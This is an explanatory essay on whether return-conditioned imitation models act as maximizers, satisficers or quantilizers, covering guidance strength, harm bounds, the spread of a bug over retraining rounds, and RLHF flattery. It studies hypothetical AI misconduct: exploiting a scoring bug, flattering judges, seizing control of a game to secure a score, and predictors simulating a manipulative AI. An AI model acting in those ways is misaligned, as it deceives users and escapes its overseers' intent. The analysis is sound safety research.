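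Frans and colleagues found that changing the guidance weight w could improve performance, although in theory raising it above 1 should have had no effect in these tests. They labelled an action good if its estimated advantage was zero or more, so each action in a given state is either always good or always bad. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last two are good. Conditioning on the label removes the first action and doubles the other two, to 0.6 and 0.4. At w = 3, the good actions are multiplied by 8 instead of 2, but rescaling brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4. A plausible explanation for the improvement is that a real network still gives bad actions some probability after the label, and a larger w removes more of it.

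Guidance can also push actions out of the range that the data cover. Suppose the force of a robot's recorded pushes is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the force of the pushes labelled good has the same spread around an average of 1. The guided pushes then vary around w. At w = 3, the average guided push is stronger than about 98% of the good ones. The networks have few examples of such strong pushes, so the ratio may be wrong. In effect, the user has made a request beyond the data without choosing a new label.

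Amin and colleagues had this problem on physical robots, where high values of w made the movements too aggressive. They relied mainly on a stricter threshold for the positive label and used guidance only at moderate strengths of 1.5 to 2.5. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, they labelled only about 10% of the data positive, which favours the fastest actions. Frans and colleagues suggest that performance fell at high w in some of their simulated tasks because the policy strayed too far from the data.

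No value of w helps if the label makes no useful difference. On the largest puzzle among the goal-reaching tasks, the model succeeded 0% of the time with the goal as its label, and setting w = 3 did not change that.

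## Does a model asked for a high score behave as a maximizer?

A system that pursues a score without limit can do harm, because a score rarely includes everything people care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gives the example of a program that has to earn money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The example comes from MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A model that only imitates traders seems unlikely to do that, but it is less clear what happens when the same model receives a very high target return. There are three candidate descriptions:

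- **Maximizer:** it takes whichever action has the highest expected score.
- **Satisficer:** it aims for a score that is good enough, here the number the user asked for, and no more.
- **Quantilizer:** it draws at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in the paper that MIRI summarizes. It is meant as a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

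### Following low requests

A maximizer would score the same whatever return the user requested. Return-conditioned models often score lower when asked to, as the Decision Transformer did in Pong. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* examines the internals of a very small model that does this. The model plays on a grid with a green goal square and obstacles that move at random. Reaching the goal earns up to 1 point, and less the longer it takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle loses 1 point and ends the episode. The training data came from another agent while it was learning the game, so it mixed good and bad play.

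| Requested return | Enters the goal | Avoids obstacles | Avoids walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no | no | yes |
| 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

When asked for a score of 0, the model survived and avoided a goal that would have earned it a point. The researchers then disabled one of the network's two attention heads. When asked for −1, the model now entered the goal if it approached from above, so that head had been keeping the model out of the goal. The researchers describe this analysis as a proof of concept. The model was less precise when asked for scores between 0 and 1, which required it to reach the goal in an exact number of steps.

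A return-conditioned model resembles a satisficer, but it copies the episodes that ended with the requested number instead of choosing the actions that best reach it. Copying can be a poor way to reach that number. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game with two actions, for example, a model asked for success picks the good action only half the time, whereas a satisficer would always pick it.

The grid model's failures also fit copying better than aiming for a score. Hitting a wall carries the same penalty as hitting an obstacle, so a system aiming for −1 could hit either, but the model hit only obstacles. The researchers attribute its avoidance of walls partly to how they encoded the squares as numbers. Larger models often miss the requested score, as Tanaka and colleagues' four-legged robot did at every target.

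A model that copies recorded play may be safer than one that aims for a target score. A system that aims for exactly 100 points could gain from taking complete control of the game before stopping at 100, because control removes the risk of missing the target. MIRI discusses a further objection, that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work. A model that copies would do these things only if the recorded player did them in episodes that scored 100, or if the network generalized unexpectedly.

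### When conditioning is a quantilizer

In a deterministic game with a fixed start, a list of actions x settles everything that happens, including the return. Let γ(x) be the probability of that list in the data. If we condition on the return being in the top fraction q, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(x \mid \text{top } q) = \begin{cases} \gamma(x)/q & \text{if the return of } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

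Conditioning exactly on the top 1% of returns gives a quantilizer with q = 0.01, apart from a rule for ties at the threshold.

The formula also limits harm. Let c(x) be any measure of harm that is never negative. No list of actions becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the data, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{conditioned}}[c] = \sum_{x \text{ in top } q} \frac{\gamma(x)}{q}\, c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_x \gamma(x)\, c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[c]$$

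With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the expected harm in the data. If one recorded run in a million causes an accident, the conditioned model causes an accident in at most one run in 10,000. Nobody has to define the harm in advance, because the inequality holds for every c.

Taylor showed that quantilization is the best strategy under this limit. If a strategy gave some list x more probability than γ(x)/q, a harm that came only from x would exceed the limit. The best strategy therefore gives the highest-scoring lists the full γ(x)/q each until the probabilities add up to 1.

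The Decision Transformer conditions on a single return instead of a top fraction. If a fraction α of the data has that return, then by the same argument the expected harm is at most 1/α times the expected harm in the data. This α is the coverage in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem, so a rarer target weakens both the limit on harm and the guarantee on performance.

### One run with a bug

Suppose a player records 1,000 runs of a deterministic racing game. Ten runs end with each whole-number score from 1 to 99, and nine end with 100. The remaining run scores 500 because it alone uses a bug that awards points when the car hits a certain wall. Assume the model has learned this data perfectly.

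| System | Share of runs that use the bug | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.1% | 50.9 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 500 |
| Satisficer aiming for 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 10% | 140 |
| Return-conditioned, request 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Return-conditioned, request 500 | 100% | 500 |

The quantilizer draws from the ten best runs, one of which uses the bug. This makes the bug 100 times as common as in the data, which is exactly the limit. A request for a score of 100 matches the nine runs without the bug, so the model never reproduces it. A request for 500 matches only the run with the bug, so the model always reproduces it.

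The same network thus behaves like a satisficer for one requested score and a maximizer for another. No run in the data scored 300. In Emmons and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on data with such a gap switched between the recorded behaviours on either side of it, so a request for 300 might produce either the best honest driving or the bug.

### Where the limit on harm fails

The limit holds only in a deterministic environment, and a little randomness can make it fail badly. Suppose a courier makes 100,000 recorded deliveries. In 99,000 of them, the door is open and the parcel arrives on time. In the other 1,000, the door is locked by chance. In 999 of those, the courier gives up and is late, and in the remaining one, the courier breaks the door down and is on time.

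A model asked to be "on time" breaks down every locked door, because the only on-time recording with a locked door is the one in which the door was broken. It breaks doors in 1% of deliveries instead of 0.001%, which is 1,000 times as often. The formula would allow only about 1% more harm than in the data, since 99% of the recordings are on time. The actual increase is much larger because the on-time recordings contain almost no locked doors, while in real deliveries doors are locked as often as in the full data.

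Labelling single actions also loosens the limit, because the limits on each action multiply over a sequence. In the robot training of Amin and colleagues, about 40% of the robot's own actions counted as positive in later rounds. If that share held in every state, asking for "positive" could make an action up to 2.5 times as likely, and a given sequence of ten actions up to 2.5¹⁰ (about 9,500) times as likely. These are worst cases, and the increase for a typical harmful sequence would be much smaller. Taylor found a related weakness in ordinary quantilizers, which behave poorly in repeated games.

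At the guarded gate, conditioning on success can multiply an action's probability by at most 1/0.24, or about 4.2. Classifier-free guidance exceeds this limit by design. With w = 5, it raised the probability of sneaking from 10% to 96%, a factor of 9.6.

Even where the limit holds, the protection it gives depends on the data. If the people in the data cut corners in one run out of 20, a limit of 100 times that rate allows the model to cut corners in every run. Taylor also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. The data may then contain large harms offset by equally large benefits, and the limit allows the model to cause more of the harms without preserving the benefits.

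### Staying close and asking for less

One argument that these models are moderate is that people who record demonstrations avoid many harms that the score doesn't measure. If no recorded cook ever left a gas stove burning, a model asked for fast cooking has no example of that to copy, even if it would save time. The model also learns from finished recordings, so it doesn't have to try dangerous actions during training. Russo's theorem gives this argument some mathematical support, since one exact round of conditioning moves the policy only a limited distance from the data.

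This protection weakens in unfamiliar situations. If a model drifts into a state that the demonstrators avoided, it has no examples to copy, and its output depends on how it generalizes. Careful demonstrators make this worse in one respect, because they leave no recordings of how to recover from a mistake.

A second argument is that the user can always ask for less. In the racing game, a request for 100 removes the bug at no cost in honest performance. But nothing in the training keeps the request low, and several of the usual rules for choosing it would go wrong here:

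- Requesting the best score in the data, as Krishnamoorthy and colleagues do for designs, means requesting 500.
- Srivastava and colleagues' rule, applied to the ten best runs, would draw every request from between 140 and 260, where there are no recordings.
- Lee and colleagues' exponential tilt, with κ = 10 and bounds of 0 and 500, would choose a return of 500 about 87% of the time in a single draw at the start.

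The tilt is the most aggressive of these because it weights each run by the size of its return, so one extreme score can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. By contrast, a rule based on rank, such as "the top 5%", counts the run with the bug as one run among 50.

A user who looked at the recordings would see that a score of 500 is suspicious. The danger is greater when legitimate scores vary widely, because a score of 110 produced by a bug would be hard to notice.

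A control is safer in this respect when its range matches the range used in training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that receives a risk level along with the user's prompt. The model is trained with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, using risk levels drawn from a fixed interval between 0 and 1. A user who stays inside that interval requests only risk levels within the training range. Returns have no such natural upper limit, though a developer could impose one by refusing requests above a chosen percentile of the training data.

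### Collecting data again and again

The limit of 100 applies to one round of conditioning on the top 1%. If the model then plays new episodes and the next round conditions on the top 1% of those, the limits multiply, so the limit after three rounds is 100 × 100 × 100, or a million. In a deterministic game, three rounds are equivalent to drawing from the best millionth of the original distribution, so an accident that occurred once in a million recorded runs could occur in every run.

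In the racing game, this takes only a few rounds. The table assumes that each round trains on 1,000 fresh runs and shows the average share of the model's runs that use the bug:

| Runs selected in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Top 5% | 2% | 40% | 100% |
| Top 10% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Top half | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

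Even if the rule keeps the top half, the bug doubles each round and takes over after ten. A lenient rule mainly delays this, although with so few cases the bug could also disappear by chance in an early round.

Engineers already use this kind of loop to optimize. In the cross-entropy method, a program draws solutions from a distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, fits the distribution to them and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) calls it a powerful tool for search in control problems. As the title indicates, the method raises a quantile of the score, such as the score that the best 1% of attempts exceed. Optimizing a quantile can therefore favor gambling, as a very high return threshold does.

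People disagree about how suddenly the use of a bug would spread in a real network. Those who expect a gradual change argue that the network trains to match its stored episodes. After one lucky discovery, the top 5% of 1,000 runs contains one run that uses the bug and 49 that don't, so a network that always used the bug would predict those 49 badly. The behaviour would stay rare for a while, and people could notice and penalize it.

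The change could be sudden because a large network does more than count how often each score occurs. It may learn from a single example that much higher scores are possible, and apply this to other situations. One score of 500 can also move the request at once if the program sets the request from an average or from the network's own estimate of which scores are possible. The case for a gradual change is therefore stronger when the program computes a percentile directly from the stored episodes. Even then, under the top-5% rule, the bug appears in about 20 of the 1,000 runs after the first round and about 400 after the second, so someone would have to look at the first 20 to catch the bug early.

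Keeping a fixed share of the original recordings in the store does little to protect against the bug. If half of the 1,000 stored runs are always originals, the bug's share under the top-5% rule rises from 2% to about 20% and then to 100%, as fast as before, because the selection ignores the lower-scoring originals. The originals would still help by giving the model examples of low returns. Without such examples, the user can lose the option of asking for a lower return, as happened with Zheng and colleagues' Hopper robot.

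### Conditioning or reinforcement learning from human feedback?

For language models, the main alternative to conditioning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the model towards answers with high predicted scores. Conditioning can use the same judgements as labels, so that the user can ask for highly rated text.

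The argument for conditioning is that RLHF trains a model towards the highest score, even when that score comes from the judges' mistakes. Suppose judges grade answers from 1 to 10 and sometimes mistake flattery for quality. Accurate, helpful answers usually get 8 or 9, and most of the 10s go to flattering ones. Requesting an 8 then produces ordinary good answers, whereas training towards the highest score produces flattery. Conditioning also keeps the variety of the data, which is useful when a person wants several suggestions.

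A conditioned model may perform worse because it has to learn what text looks like at every rating, which is harder than learning to produce one kind of good text. Its advantage over RLHF also shrinks as the requested rating becomes more extreme. A request for a 10 brings back the flattery, because the highest-scoring answers are flattering whichever method finds them.

RLHF can also be a limited search, because developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that training with this penalty approaches a Bayesian update, in which the original model is the starting belief and the reward determines the strength of the evidence for each answer. This is the same exponential tilt that Kumar and colleagues derived for target returns. A strong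 penalty keeps the update small, and without a penalty the update has no limit. In this theory, the strength of the tilt matters more than whether it comes from RLHF or from conditioning on a high return.

Hubinger and colleagues use the name *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* for the corresponding claim about real models, which is that a model still predicts text after RLHF, but under a condition that the reward has selected. They consider it plausible but uncertain. One piece of evidence against it is that RLHF often makes a model settle on a single way of getting a high reward, which an exact Bayesian update would not do. They suggest that this loss of variety might be good for safety, although it counts against RLHF in the argument above.

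### What an improbable request implies

A request for something rare can change what a predictor infers about the source. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A model asked to continue such a game should therefore predict a computer's moves.

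An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AIs write one in every 1,000 texts, and a proof of a certain quality appears in one in a million human texts and one in 100 AI texts. A billion texts would then include about 1,000 such proofs by people and 10,000 by AIs. A predictor asked for a proof of that quality should put the chance of an AI author at about 91%, compared with 0.1% for a randomly chosen text.

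For a chess program this is harmless. Hubinger and colleagues worry about requests such as one for a complete solution to AI safety, because a predictor might infer that the most likely author is a dangerous AI trying to manipulate the reader, and then write what it predicts such an AI would write. Their concern applies to models with broad knowledge of the world, and it is hard to see how it would arise in a robot controller trained only on recordings of walking.

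Some remedies change the condition to make a human author more likely, for example by asking about a world in which AI progress has stalled. These remedies are limited if the predictor gives some probability to a powerful AI that already exists and can fake any evidence. When the condition is less probable than the existence of such an AI, the AI becomes the more likely explanation, and adding further conditions lowers the probability even more.

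Another remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring the model's performance down the list, and stopping when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can do adds risk without gain. But the stopping rule depends on a measure that reflects true performance. In the racing game, the score keeps improving as the request rises from 100 to 500, so a user following the rule would end up at the bug.

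Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a predictor could produce work that nobody in its data could have done, because under the right condition it can predict that someone capable of that work exists. They see no reason to expect an imitator to exceed the people it copies. On this view, a model that generalizes well from its labels is more useful than one that only copies, but also harder to keep within the range of recorded behaviour.

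Training might also produce something other than a predictor, such as an agent that predicts well only because doing so serves a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues think, on theoretical grounds, that this is less likely with prediction than with most other training objectives. Once a model understands the world, "predict the next item" takes very little extra to specify, far less than "do what people want". But a model that predicts people well must be able to represent long-term planning, and later reinforcement learning could make use of that ability.

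Imitation training therefore does not always yield moderate systems. The training objective does not favor high scores, and one round of exact conditioning on a common return in a predictable environment stays close to the data. But a developer who uses extreme requests, strong guidance or many rounds of new data can turn the same objective into a search for whatever scores highest. Judging whether such a system is moderate requires knowing how it chooses its request and how often it has trained on its own results.
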